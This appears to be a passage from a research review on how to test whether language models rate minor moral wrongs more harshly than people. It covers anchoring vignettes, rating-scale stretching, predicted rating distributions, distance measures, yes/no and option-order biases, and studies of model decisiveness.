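To get a single answer, a researcher would fix the severity of the anchors, use them to locate the model's cut-points, and leave the severity of the minor wrongs free. But a neutral act and a grave crime give little information about the cut-points in the middle. Nearly everyone answers "not at all wrong" to buying bread and "extremely wrong" to putting broken glass in children's cereal, wherever they draw the line between "not too wrong" and "somewhat wrong". Locating that line requires anchors of middling severity, and people and models may disagree about how wrong those acts are.

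### Anchoring vignettes in survey research

Survey researchers have used anchors for two decades to compare people who understand the same question differently. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed the method for concepts such as political freedom and political efficacy, roughly a person's sense of having a say in government. Respondents rate their own situation and then rate hypothetical people, described in short vignettes, on the same scale. Because everyone reads the same vignettes, differences in the vignette ratings show how respondents use the scale differently.

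Suppose two respondents both rate their own political influence 3 out of 5. The first gives a 2 to a vignette about a villager whose complaints get occasional replies, and so claims more influence than the villager. The second gives the villager a 4, and so claims less. Their identical 3s therefore describe different situations. Recoding each answer by its place relative to the vignettes is a very simple way to remove this problem. King and colleagues also developed a statistical model for surveys that only have the budget to show the vignettes to some respondents.

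The method depends on respondents using the scale the same way for themselves and for the vignettes, and on their understanding the situation in each vignette, on average, the same way.

For moral ratings, the minor wrong takes the place of the self-assessment, and the anchors take the place of the vignettes. The first assumption requires a model to use the scale consistently from one act to the next, which is reasonable if all the prompts are alike. The second is much harder to accept, because how wrong an anchor act is is part of what the researcher wants to compare, whereas whether a villager's complaints get replies is a fact about the story. If a model is stricter than people about the anchors as well, the method will treat that strictness as a difference in scale use. So anchoring can only show whether a model is strict about minor wrongs relative to the anchors, which is at least the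 version of the claim that matters for rudeness and small lies.

*Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (King and Wand, 2007) develops methods for evaluating and choosing anchors, because the choice affects the result. The order of the questions may matter too. *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* (Hopkins and King, 2010) describes the usual procedure, in which the self-assessment comes first. If a model sees the anchors before the minor wrong, it can compare the wrong with them, and the hate speech results suggest that changing the order can shift its answers.

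The anchors must also come from the same kind of question. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that models role-playing survey respondents avoided the endpoints. People chose an extreme answer 27% of the time, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.4-mini. For questions like those, b would probably be below 1, so a correction factor taken from an ordinary survey could make a model's moral ratings look more extreme than they are.

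### What the published ratings imply

No published study seems to have applied any of these corrections to people's and models' ratings of minor wrongs. Sachdeva and Boudol's analysis of hateful comments comes closest. But some published averages are detailed enough to attempt a rough correction.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, GPT-4o-mini rated copying a classmate's notes −2.37 and people rated it −1.27, so the model's rating was 1.87 times as far from zero. The table compares GPT-4o-mini's actual ratings with those predicted by multiplying every human rating by 1.87 and capping the results at the ends of the scale.

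| Act | People | 1.87 × people, cut off at ±4 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whipping a pony for breaking loose | −1.96 | −3.67 | −3.58 |
| Copying a classmate's exam answers | −2.24 | −4.00 | −3.80 |
| Closing the lift door on a neighbour | −2.36 | −4.00 | −3.47 |
| Executing surrendering troops | −2.49 | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| Spreading a false rumour | −3.14 | −4.00 | −3.85 |
| Shaking a baby | −3.49 | −4.00 | −4.00 |
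| Paying off debts first | 2.56 | 4.00 | 3.70 |
| Finding a briefcase's owner | 3.36 | 4.00 | 3.64 |

The guess misses the model's ratings by 0.20 points on average, while the unadjusted human ratings miss them by 1.06. A strong stretch that runs into the endpoint would also explain why the model barely distinguishes between bad acts, since every act that people rate below about −2.1 would land at the bottom of the scale.

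This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the pony's rating is well away from the endpoint. A model that gave ±3.8 to everything would fit the other seven acts about as well. But one factor fits both the wrongs and the good acts, whereas strictness about wrongs would not by itself explain the high rating of paying off debts.

Anchoring the same figures seems to give the opposite result. With 0 as the neutral point and shaking a baby as the grave wrong, copying the notes lies 36% of the way along for people and 59% for GPT-4o-mini, which makes the model look simply harsher. But the model rates shaking a baby at exactly −4.00, the end of the scale. If the stretch is real, that act belongs at about −6.5, and the difference disappears. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on how the model would rate the act on a longer scale.

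Acts that people rate between −1.5 and +1.5 would best show whether a model stretches people's ratings or is only strict about small wrongs, because multiplying those ratings by 1.87 keeps them clear of the endpoints. A small kindness that people rate +1 should get about +1.9 if the model stretches ratings, and about +1 if it is only strict about small wrongs. The thirty original scenarios contain no acts in this range.

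Data from the study of 21 models could fill the gap. Kirgis has put the code online, and the vignettes include breaches of social norms that could serve as neutral anchors. But most models rated these breaches about 0 on the 0 to 4 scale. If they also rated the gravest acts 4, a minor wrong's rescaled position would be about its raw rating divided by 4, and anchoring would correct nothing in the models' ratings.

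Dillion and colleagues' 144 scenarios suit the test better because their scale is two-sided. Given the pairs of averages for each scenario, a censored regression would estimate a and b for GPT-5 and Qwen. The prediction errors for the mildest wrongs would then show whether either model judges them more harshly than its use of the scale predicts.

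## Asking models to predict how people's ratings are distributed

Researchers who want to know how people would rate an act can ask a model to predict the ratings. The prompt describes a group of people who rated the act and asks what share of them chose each number, or what the average and standard deviation of their ratings were. This prediction is separate from the model's own rating, which it gives when asked how wrong it finds the act. Because one reply can describe the whole group's ratings, it doesn't matter that the model gives nearly the same answer on every run.

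Dillion and colleagues asked models to predict how people's ratings of their 144 moral scenarios were distributed, and the predictions matched people's disagreement much better than repeated sampling did. They conclude that models' moral judgments vary little partly because of how researchers ask for them. That seems right, but it is less clear what the result implies about models' harshness toward minor wrongs, because the prompts differed in more than their format.

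### Five procedures

For the baseline, each of the four models rated each scenario 500 times at temperature 1. The other procedures used a single reply at temperature 0, with one retry if the reply was unusable.

The proportions procedure asks the model to estimate how likely participants are to choose each of the nine ratings from −4 to +4. The mean-plus-standard-deviation procedure asks only for those two numbers. The researchers then draw 1,000 values from a bell curve with the predicted mean and standard deviation, cut off at −4 and +4, and round each value to a whole number. An expanded version also asks how lopsided the ratings are, how heavy their tails are and whether they have two peaks. A hybrid procedure averages the model's stated proportion and the bell-curve share for each rating.

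The bell curve represents ratings of grave wrongs much less accurately than ratings of minor ones. Suppose a model predicts that ratings of some atrocity average −3.5 with a standard deviation of 1.3. About a third of that curve lies below −4. Once the researchers cut that part off, the remaining values average about −2.8, and only 23% of them round to −4, although most people would probably answer −4. For a minor wrong with a predicted average of −1.5 and the same standard deviation, the cut moves the average by less than 0.1.

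A single bell curve also can't represent two camps, such as the people who saw nothing wrong with copying a classmate's notes and those who considered it cheating. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) similarly notes, in discussing models as experimental subjects, that human answers have more distinct peaks, while models' answers typically have one.

### Two distances between distributions

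To score a prediction, the researchers compare the predicted shares with the real ones. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

TVD = ½ × (|p_1 − q_1| + |p_2 − q_2| + …)

Here p_k is the share of people who chose answer k and q_k is the predicted share. The result is the fraction of the predicted crowd that would have to change answers to match the real crowd. Earth mover's distance also counts how far their answers would have to move. It treats one distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape it into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance.

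Here is an invented example with three answers, numbered 0, 1 and 2:

| | Not wrong (0) | Somewhat wrong (1) | Very wrong (2) | Mean | Total variation | Earth mover's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 50% | 30% | 1.1 | | |
| Forecast A | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Forecast B | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Always "somewhat wrong" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

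Forecasts A and B each put 20% of people in the wrong place, so their total variation is the same. But A moves people between neighbouring answers, while B moves them from one end of the scale to the other, so B's earth mover's distance is twice A's. The forecast in the last row has almost the right mean but is the worst on both measures because it has no spread.

Total variation distance ranges from 0 to 1. Earth mover's distance is measured in scale points, so it can reach 8 on a scale from −4 to +4. It is always at least as large as the difference between the two distributions' means.

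Predicted ratings can vary enough and still be inaccurate. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), one model-generated sample had a standard deviation 1.33 times that of the human sample, but its average was well below the human average and its overall distance from the human answers was large.

### Results for the moral scenarios

Averaged over the four models, the five procedures scored as follows, with lower numbers meaning a closer match to people:

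| Procedure | Total variation | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Mean plus standard deviation | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Expanded | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| Hybrid | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Stated proportions | 0.42 | 1.32 |

Every procedure that asked about people beat repeated sampling on total variation. On earth mover's distance, stated proportions did worse than sampling, mainly because of two models. GPT-3.5 scored 1.61 with proportions and 1.43 with sampling. Qwen-3-32B scored 1.92 with proportions and 1.16 with sampling, and its proportions were usable for only 81 of the 144 scenarios.

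Dividing earth mover's distance by total variation shows roughly how far the misplaced probability had to move. This is about 3.5 points for Qwen's proportions and 2.3 for GPT-5's, so Qwen must often have put its probability far from people's answers, perhaps even on the wrong side of neutral. Confusion about the format, such as listing the nine shares in the wrong order, seems at least as likely a cause as poor knowledge of what people think, because Qwen's own ratings were closer to people's averages than those of any other model in the study. The simpler prompt, which asked for a mean and standard deviation, also helped Qwen little. On the 73 scenarios where all five procedures worked, its earth mover's distance was 1.14 with that prompt and 1.10 with sampling.

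GPT-5 improved most clearly. Its total variation fell from 0.54 with sampling to 0.27 with stated proportions, and its earth mover's distance fell from 1.10 to 0.61. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable. The difference between halves of the human sample implies that about 90 people rated each scenario, and with so few raters even a perfect forecast would have a total variation of roughly 0.1 from the observed shares. Stating proportions therefore removed well over half of GPT-5's avoidable error.

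Some of this success may come from familiarity with the 2023 scenarios. When GPT-5 predicted proportions, its earth mover's distance was 0.69 on the new scenarios, which implies about 0.53 on the old ones. With sampling, it was about 1.1 on both. People disagreed slightly more about the new scenarios, which could explain a little of the gap between old and new. Even on the new scenarios, the predicted proportions were much closer to people's ratings than the sampled ratings were.

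The models were less good at predicting which acts divide people. Across scenarios, the correlation between a model's predicted standard deviation and the actual one was .32 for GPT-3.5, .35 for GPT-4o-mini and .53 for GPT-5. Even GPT-5's predictions account for only about 28% of the variation in how much people disagreed. They also seem to exaggerate the differences between scenarios. When GPT-5 predicted a standard deviation one point larger for one scenario than for another, the actual difference was only about 0.28 points. A model can do well on the distances by predicting a typical amount of disagreement for every scenario, even if it can't predict that people disagree about copied notes and agree about broken glass.

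### Evidence from other surveys

The same paper's 32-country survey of family values gives a cleaner comparison, because the sampling prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant. Every procedure therefore asked about people, and only the format changed. On the 36 questions with fixed answers, pooled over all countries, GPT-4.1's total variation was 0.52 with sampling and 0.13 with stated proportions. Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 0.55 to 0.24.

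Llama also answered as 500 real participants per country, each described by age, sex, education and so on. This gave a total variation of 0.37, better than plain sampling but worse than asking for the proportions. The survey data came out after both models' training cutoffs, so the models can't have memorised these results, although earlier editions of the survey may have helped them.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) had already found the same ordering in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They asked models to reproduce how groups such as Democrats or women answered surveys, and collected the models' answers in several ways. GPT-4's token probabilities, which repeated sampling draws from, had a total variation distance of 0.550 from the groups' actual answers. The distance fell to 0.278 when GPT-4 wrote out a string of 30 answers, and to 0.229 when it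 stated the percentages. Giving every answer an equal share scored 0.363, so the token probabilities were less accurate than a uniform guess.

Meister and colleagues told a model the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. Its token probabilities were far from the stated bias, but it came much closer when it wrote percentages or a string of 30 flips. Meister and colleagues call this the knowledge-to-simulation gap. For moral ratings, it means that a model can give −4 on nearly every run and still report that a third of people would say −2.

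On two of the same study's datasets, crowd workers who guessed how others had answered scored 0.250, and GPT-4's stated percentages scored 0.204 (lower is better). So the better models guess opinions somewhat more accurately than people do, but Meister and colleagues point out that nobody would base a survey on people's guesses about each other.

Newer comparisons mostly agree. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found stated distributions generally more accurate than sampled ones on nine tasks. The main exceptions were models trained on human behaviour. Centaur, a version of Llama trained on psychology experiments, ranked second when sampled and last when asked to state the distribution. *QSTN* (2025) compared eight ways of generating survey answers with ten open models and found that stated distributions matched subgroups of American voters significantly better on most datasets. For predicting individual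 respondents' answers, *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that restricting the model to the available answers worked best and that stated distributions helped only on some datasets.

Predicting how a group's answers are distributed is easier than predicting which people give which answers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographics of real survey respondents and compared the models' answers with simple baselines, such as a lookup table of what people with those demographics usually say. No model beat the strongest baseline. The models also overstated how much identity affects people's answers. A person's politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. If the same is true of moral ratings, a model might correctly predict that people disagree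 about a minor wrong but badly mispredict which people judge it more harshly.

### What changed along with the format

In the moral scenarios, the sampling prompt asked the model to rate "how unethical or ethical the scenario is" and didn't mention other people. The other prompts told the model to imagine that a sample of participants had rated the scenario, and asked about their ratings. So two things changed when GPT-5's total variation fell from 0.54 to 0.27. The model gave nine numbers instead of one, and it predicted people's ratings instead of rating the scenario itself.

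The family survey suggests that the change of format alone would have helped a lot, at least with the spread. But this doesn't settle whether a model's harsh rating of a minor wrong comes from the prompt, because the improvement in these scores is mostly about spread. People's ratings of the 144 scenarios had an average standard deviation of about 1.35. If they followed a bell curve, a rater who always gave the exact human average would have an earth mover's distance of about 1.07, almost as bad as the 1.10 for GPT-5's sampled ratings. That rater wouldn't be harsh at all, so the fall from 1.10 to 0.61 isn't evidence that any harshness has gone away.

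A rater who gives more extreme ratings than the average person can even score better on this distance than one who always gives the average rating. If 70% of people give the broken glass a −4 and the rest a −3, a rater who always gives −4 has an earth mover's distance of 0.3, while one who always gives the average, −3.7, has a distance of 0.42.

Predicting other people's ratings well doesn't show that one's own rating is a mistake. A strict teacher may know which essays her colleagues would pass and still fail some of them. If a model gives a rude remark −2.5 and correctly predicts that people would average −1.6, one could say that it understands how people use the scale and disagrees with them about the remark. The two numbers together would be better evidence of strictness than the −2.5 alone.

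The paper's analysis of confidence has the same problem. The models rated each scenario and then said how confident they were in that rating. GPT-5's confidence was essentially unrelated to how far its rating was from the human average (r = −.02), and Dillion and colleagues describe such confidence scores as poorly calibrated. This criticism would be fair if the models had been asked to predict people's ratings, but the prompt asked how ethical the act was, and a model can be confident that an act is worse than most people think. GPT-5 did tend to be less confident about acts that people disagreed about more (r = −.44).

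Stated distributions can be ambiguous in the opposite direction. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked eight models for percentages on 144 questions from the World Values Survey. In the basic condition the prompt named no country, and the paper treats the percentages as the model's own opinions. It's hard to say whose opinions they are, because one model can't be 31% in agreement with a statement the way a population can. The model might be reporting its uncertainty, or a guess about people in general.

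Liu and colleagues' results are at least consistent with models guessing how people in general would answer. They score each model as 1 minus the earth mover's distance divided by the length of the scale, so 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5 averaged 0.862 across countries, so its answers were off by about 14% of the scale. Telling GPT-5 to answer as a member of a particular country raised its score from 0.883 to 0.913 for Germany and from 0.835 to 0.895 for China. They also found that DeepSeek-R1 seemed to reflect an average view across countries when the prompt didn't specify a country.

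Models' answers can depend heavily on the subject of a question. *Whose Norms?* (2026) asked about following cultural norms in two ways, as a personal choice and as a judgment about the norm. Models allowed for personal preference in 32.6% of answers to the personal questions and 15.3% of answers about norms, a substantially larger difference than in people. Neither wording asks models to predict other people's ratings, but given this result, it is risky to assume that changing the subject won't affect their answers.

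### Own rating minus predicted rating

The more informative number is the difference between a model's own rating of an act and its prediction of people's average rating of that act. It splits the gap between the model and people into two parts:

own − people = (own − predicted) + (predicted − people)

The first part is how far the model departs from what it expects of people, and the second is its error about people. Here are three invented models that rate the same minor wrong equally harshly:

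| | People's average | Own rating | Predicted human average | Own − predicted | Predicted − people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −1.6 | −2.5 | −1.6 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Model B | −1.6 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Model C | −1.6 | −2.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

Comparing average ratings doesn't distinguish these models. Model A looks strict because it predicts that people would give milder ratings than its own. Model B gives a harsher rating than people do, but apparently predicts that they would give the same one. It may misinterpret what −2.5 means to people, or it may be wrong about their views. Model C shows some of both patterns.

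This comparison avoids some of the problems with the numbered scale because both answers come from the same model on the same scale. If the model stretches every number it gives, it stretches both answers. There is some evidence that models stretch their predictions, as GPT-4.1 did in the family survey.

But the gap can reflect things other than strictness. Someone who rates the broken glass −4, the most common answer, and correctly predicts an average of −3.7 has a gap of −0.3 without being unusually strict. A model might also use the endpoints freely in its own ratings but predict that people avoid them, which would create a gap on every kind of act.

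Including good acts would help here too. If models are strict about minor wrongs, there should be a gap on a rude remark but little or none on paying off debts.

Asking for the whole distribution helps with the other problem, because it shows where the model's rating falls among the ratings it predicts people would give. Say a model gives a rude remark −3 and predicts that 5% of people would give it −4, 15% would give it −3, 30% would give it −2, 30% would give it −1 and 20% would give it 0. By that prediction, its rating is harsher than 80% of people's. For the broken glass, it might answer −4 and predict that 70% of people would too. Both ratings are below the predicted average, but only the first is unusual among the predicted ratings.

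People should answer both questions as well. They tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, which psychologists call the false consensus effect, and *People will agree what I think* (2024) investigates this effect in language models. If a model's prediction leans toward its own rating, the gap between the two will be too small, and a strict model could look like Model B. Asking for the rating and the prediction in separate conversations, or in both orders, would show how much one answer affects the other.

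No published study seems to report this gap for moral ratings. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) measures one side of it. GPT-4.5 predicted how socially appropriate people would find 555 everyday scenarios, and its predictions explained 89% of the variance in the average human ratings. That is impressive for the sort of mild misbehaviour that matters here, but the predictions could correlate this strongly with the human averages and still be more extreme. The study also doesn't compare the predictions with GPT-4.5's own view of the same behaviour.

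In their expanded procedure, Dillion and colleagues ask a model for its own rating of a scenario and, immediately afterwards, for the average rating that a sample of people would give it. Four models answered both questions for nearly all of the 144 scenarios, but the paper doesn't report the difference between the two answers. The questions always came in the same order, and the first uses "unethical" where the second uses "immoral", so comparing the answers would need some care.

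The published figures allow a rough guess at how far GPT-5's own ratings were from its predictions of people's ratings. The difference between two means can't exceed the earth mover's distance, so the averages implied by its predicted proportions differed from people's averages by at most 0.61 points on average across scenarios. Its own ratings had a mean squared error of 1.00, which corresponds to an average error of about 0.8 points if the errors are normally distributed. GPT-5's own ratings would then differ from its predictions by at least about 0.2 points on average. The difference could be smaller if a few very large errors account for most of the 1.00. This calculation can't show whether GPT-5's own ratings were harsher or just further from neutral in both directions, or whether the minor wrongs contributed much to the difference. Subtracting its predicted averages from its own ratings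 in the original data would answer both questions.

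## Tests with other question formats and ratings of things other than wrongs

If models seem harsh about minor wrongs only because of how they use numbered scales, they should seem less harsh when they answer without a scale. Researchers have asked models for verdicts, yes-or-no answers, choices between two options and plain quantities. These formats also distort answers, and some of the distortions look a lot like strictness.

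### Verdicts on everyday disputes

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, had seven models judge 10,826 posts from the Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Most posts on the forum are about minor wrongs. The models chose from the forum's verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other person is, both are, neither is, or the post gives too little information. The human verdict for each post was the one in its top-rated comment.

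In one post, a woman refused to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her sister, who has social anxiety. The top comment blamed the poster, and so did GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 sided with the poster, Gemma blamed both sisters, and GPT-4 and Mistral blamed neither. Over all the posts, the verdicts came out as follows:

| | Only the poster at fault | Both at fault | Neither at fault |
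|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | 17% | about 2% | about 2% |
| GPT-4 | 12.7% | about 5% | about 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.3% | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 8.3% | under 5% | under 5% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 7.3% | under 5% | under 5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 79.2% | 5.1% | 15.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.2% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 14.7% | 24.4% | 0% |

(The paper prints GPT-4's last two figures as 0.05% and 0.06%, but its verdicts then add up to only 88%, so these are probably proportions.)

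Reddit users blamed the poster, alone or jointly, in about 19% of cases. Llama 2 did so in 84%, and GPT-3.5, Mistral and Gemma in roughly 40%. GPT-4 blamed the poster about as often as Reddit users did, and Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 were more lenient, so the models don't share a tendency to find fault with the poster.

Blaming the poster is also an imperfect sign of strictness, because clearing the poster usually means blaming someone else. A judge who is strict about small wrongs should blame both sides more often than people do, and blame neither side less often. GPT-3.5 and Gemma did this. Mistral gave each of these verdicts far more often than people did, which looks more like reluctance to take sides.

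Most of the models gave fairly consistent verdicts across repeated runs, especially Claude Haiku and GPT-4. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.89 and 0.85, while Gemma and Llama 2 scored 0.41 and 0.37. Agreement between different models was generally even lower. GPT-4, for example, scored 0.31 with GPT-3.5 and 0.34 with the Reddit users. So verdicts generally varied more between models than between runs of the same model, and a finding that models are strict could depend on which ones a researcher picked. All seven models are now several generations old.

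### The pull toward "no"

Some models favor the answer "no" to yes-or-no questions, whatever it means. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 answered "no" more often than people did, even when the researchers reversed the question so that "no" stood for the opposite decision. People's answers changed somewhat with the wording but didn't consistently favor either word. The same bias appeared with rewritten dilemmas and with disputes from the Reddit forum. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, gives a fuller account of the paper's four studies.

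Suppose that an unbiased model would accept some act half the time, and that a bias toward answering "no" lowers the rate of "yes" answers by 20 percentage points. The biased model says yes 30% of the time whether it is asked if the act is acceptable or if it is wrong, so it looks strict on the first question and lenient on the second. Averaging the implied acceptance rates, 30% and 70%, recovers the 50%. A study that uses only one of these questions can find strictness or leniency that comes entirely from the wording.

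The bias seems to come from chatbot tuning. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed it strongly, but a version without that tuning didn't, and neither did Centaur, the version trained on psychology experiments.

The models also favoured inaction more than people did. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this in *OMIT the Action* by describing each dilemma twice. In one version, a friend is waiting for your instruction to put down a badly injured deer, and you are asked whether you will give it. In the other, he will put the deer down unless you stop him, and you are asked whether you will. Answering "no" to both shows a preference for inaction, since the deer lives in the first case and dies in the second. Across 218 dilemmas, the share answered "no" both times ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, with GPT-4o-mini at 45%.

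But "no" means inaction in both versions of the deer story, so a model that simply tends to answer "no" would get the same score. Lee and colleagues also picked dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed, and the average rate on the dilemmas they left out was only about 12%. If the preference for inaction is real, it could make a model rate some minor wrongs more harshly, because most vignettes describe something a person does, like insulting a waiter, and few describe something a person fails to do. Nobody seems to have tested whether models rate wrongs of omission more leniently.

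One result in Cheung, Maier and Lieder's study does look like higher moral standards. In dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought, the models endorsed the altruistic choice more often than people did. Someone who expects more sacrifice might well judge small acts of selfishness more severely. The researchers caution that tuning for helpfulness could also produce these answers.

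*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a previous generation of models leaned toward "no". In English, replacing neutral A and B options with yes and no raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. Not all models lean this way, however. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models on 20 dilemmas and found mixed results.

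In a yes-or-no question, the verdict, the word for it and its position among the options all change together. Huang varied them separately and scored the bias from each on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no bias. With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 toward "no". Most of this (−0.70) came from the word and the rest from the option's position. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had almost no bias in yes-or-no questions (−0.08), but when it answered with neutral labels it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed (+0.42). If the same holds for ordinary wrongs, asking "Is this wrong?" would bias Sonnet 4.5 toward answering that an act isn't wrong, and asking with neutral labels would bias Luna toward answering that it is.

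Huang also had the models rate each course of action on numbered scales, and these ratings were much steadier than the yes-or-no answers. Changing the range from 0–10 to 0–100, reversing the direction or rewording the question moved a model's position by about 0.10 to 0.21 on the same −1 to +1 range. So yes-or-no answers are a poor replacement for numbers, at least for these models. But steady ratings don't show that models use numbers as people do. Huang subtracted the rating of one course of action from the rating of the alternative, which would hide any tendency to rate both too high or too low by the same amount. A tendency to exaggerate the difference between them could appear in every version of the scale, so comparing versions might not reveal it.

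Free-text answers may be the best way to avoid both problems. Huang had models state their decisions in their own words and had a second model classify them. Classifiers from two companies agreed on 99.3% of the cases both scored, and the results correlated at about .87 with the numbered ratings.

### Option labels and order

Forced choices between two options have a similar weakness. The Moral Machine experiment asks whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave several models such scenarios and found that the models broadly shared people's preferences but might lean toward "more uncompromising decisions", which seems similar to the extreme ratings on moral scales.

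Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, traced part of Takemoto's results to the way his program generated the scenarios. When the choice was between people and pets, "Case 1" spared the pets in 6,278 scenarios and the people in 2,039, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to prefer pets by about three to one. Llama 2 mostly answered "Case 1". When Oh and Demberg renamed the options "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 nearly always chose "(B)" or gave an invalid answer, and its apparent preferences almost entirely reversed.

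They then balanced the scenarios and tried 16 versions of the prompt on four open models. The largest, Llama 3.1 70B, made the same choice in all 16 versions for 12.6% of scenarios, and each of the others did so for at most 1.3%. Random guessing would give about 0.003%, so the scenarios did influence the answers. The 70B model was most consistent in choices between people and pets or between more and fewer lives, and least consistent in choices between men and women. Formatting seems to matter most when a model has no strong reason to prefer either option.

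Asking which of two acts is worse would remove the numbered scale, and it would work well for comparing an insult with a stabbing. Two minor wrongs are much closer in severity, so the order and labels of the options could easily determine the answer. Researchers would need to present every pair in both orders. Huang's results suggest that newer models need this precaution too, since many still favoured an option because of its position.

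### Indecision

Choices between options can also show how decisive a model is, without a rating scale that has endpoints to pick. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave models scenarios in which two patients need the same kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Earlier studies had asked people to make the same choices. Each model responded to 14 scenarios, 60 times each.

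People chose the less popular patient 17.31% of the time. The models did so between 0.24% of the time (Llama 3.3 70B, two answers out of 840) and 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku). These figures apparently count departures from each group's own majority. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, the opposite of what people chose, so it would have scored above 6.19% if measured against the human majority. The figures therefore measure how much each model's answers varied, not how well they matched people's.

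The models gave no numbers, so this low variation can't come from a habit of giving extreme ones. A tendency to give the most common human answer could explain it in the easy scenarios, where typically more than 90% of people agreed and the models agreed with them. But in several of the scenarios that divide people, most models consistently chose the patient that most people did not choose.

In another experiment, respondents could choose to flip a coin. People used this option in almost all scenarios. The models rarely did, although Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the rest. Changing the option to "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. The models' rare use of these options is better evidence of unusual decisiveness than the lack of variation between runs, because a single respondent can be undecided but can't disagree with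 itself the way a crowd can.

It isn't clear what people mean by flipping a coin, though. In *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State news story (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini suggests that people may express indecision because they don't want to accept agency. A model that never flips the coin may lack that motive. Dickerson and colleagues also trained four models on 3,960 human decisions. These models began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the people hadn't flipped one.

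*Crocodile Tears*, a Harvard working paper by Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, found a mismatch between how difficult models rate a choice and how they make it. Four models each went through three kinds of business decision 15 times. A routine trade-off sets two ordinary goods against each other, such as a higher salary against a shorter commute. A taboo trade-off sets a moral value against an ordinary one, such as worker safety against profit. A tragic trade-off sets two moral values against each other, such as worker safety against protecting the environment.

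The models rated tragic and routine trade-offs as about equally difficult (4.69 and 4.93) and taboo ones as much easier (2.30). People choose more or less at random between the options of a tragic trade-off, but the models chose worker safety or flood prevention in 52 of 60 runs (86.67%). In the other eight runs, they gave the midpoint six times and chose the other option twice.

The count overstates the models' certainty, because they answered on a sliding scale and the count treats any lean toward an option as a choice. The averages suggest that the midpoint was 4 and that 1 meant a firm choice of the first option. If so, the models leaned only moderately on tragic trade-offs, though almost always in the same direction. Their average answer of 2.65 was 45% of the way from the midpoint to the end of the scale, compared with 84% for taboo trade-offs (1.48).

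Some of the leaning may have come from the order of the options. Worker safety and flood prevention were both listed first. In the routine trade-offs too, 26 of the 29 runs that took a side chose the first option, which is consistent with a pull toward whichever option comes first. Swapping the options would test this. The other 31 routine runs gave the exact midpoint, so these models don't always avoid the middle of a scale.

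### Reasonable amounts

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, used neither a rating scale nor fixed options. They asked 500 people and 26 models to name amounts for 25 situations that the law might judge by a standard of reasonableness, such as how long a police traffic stop should take. About half of the people named the amount they considered reasonable, and the rest named the amount they considered ideal. Each model answered every question 20 times at temperature 1.

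An amount has no upper endpoint, and it can show severity fairly directly. Someone who tolerates fewer weeks of delay is stricter about delay. These were some of the median answers:

| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
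| Length of a non-compete agreement | 6 months | 12 months |
| Carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

On all five, the models were more lenient toward the government or a company than people were. The questions closest to everyday wrongdoing gave mixed results. Patel and colleagues found no significant difference between people and models in the number of inappropriate comments a coworker can make before someone should report the coworker. The models accepted a larger gap than people did between a used car's odometer reading and its true mileage, which seems lenient about a small deception. They were less tolerant than people of data breaches and of extra costs on a building contract. If the models had a general tendency to condemn small wrongs, they would have been stricter than people on all four questions.

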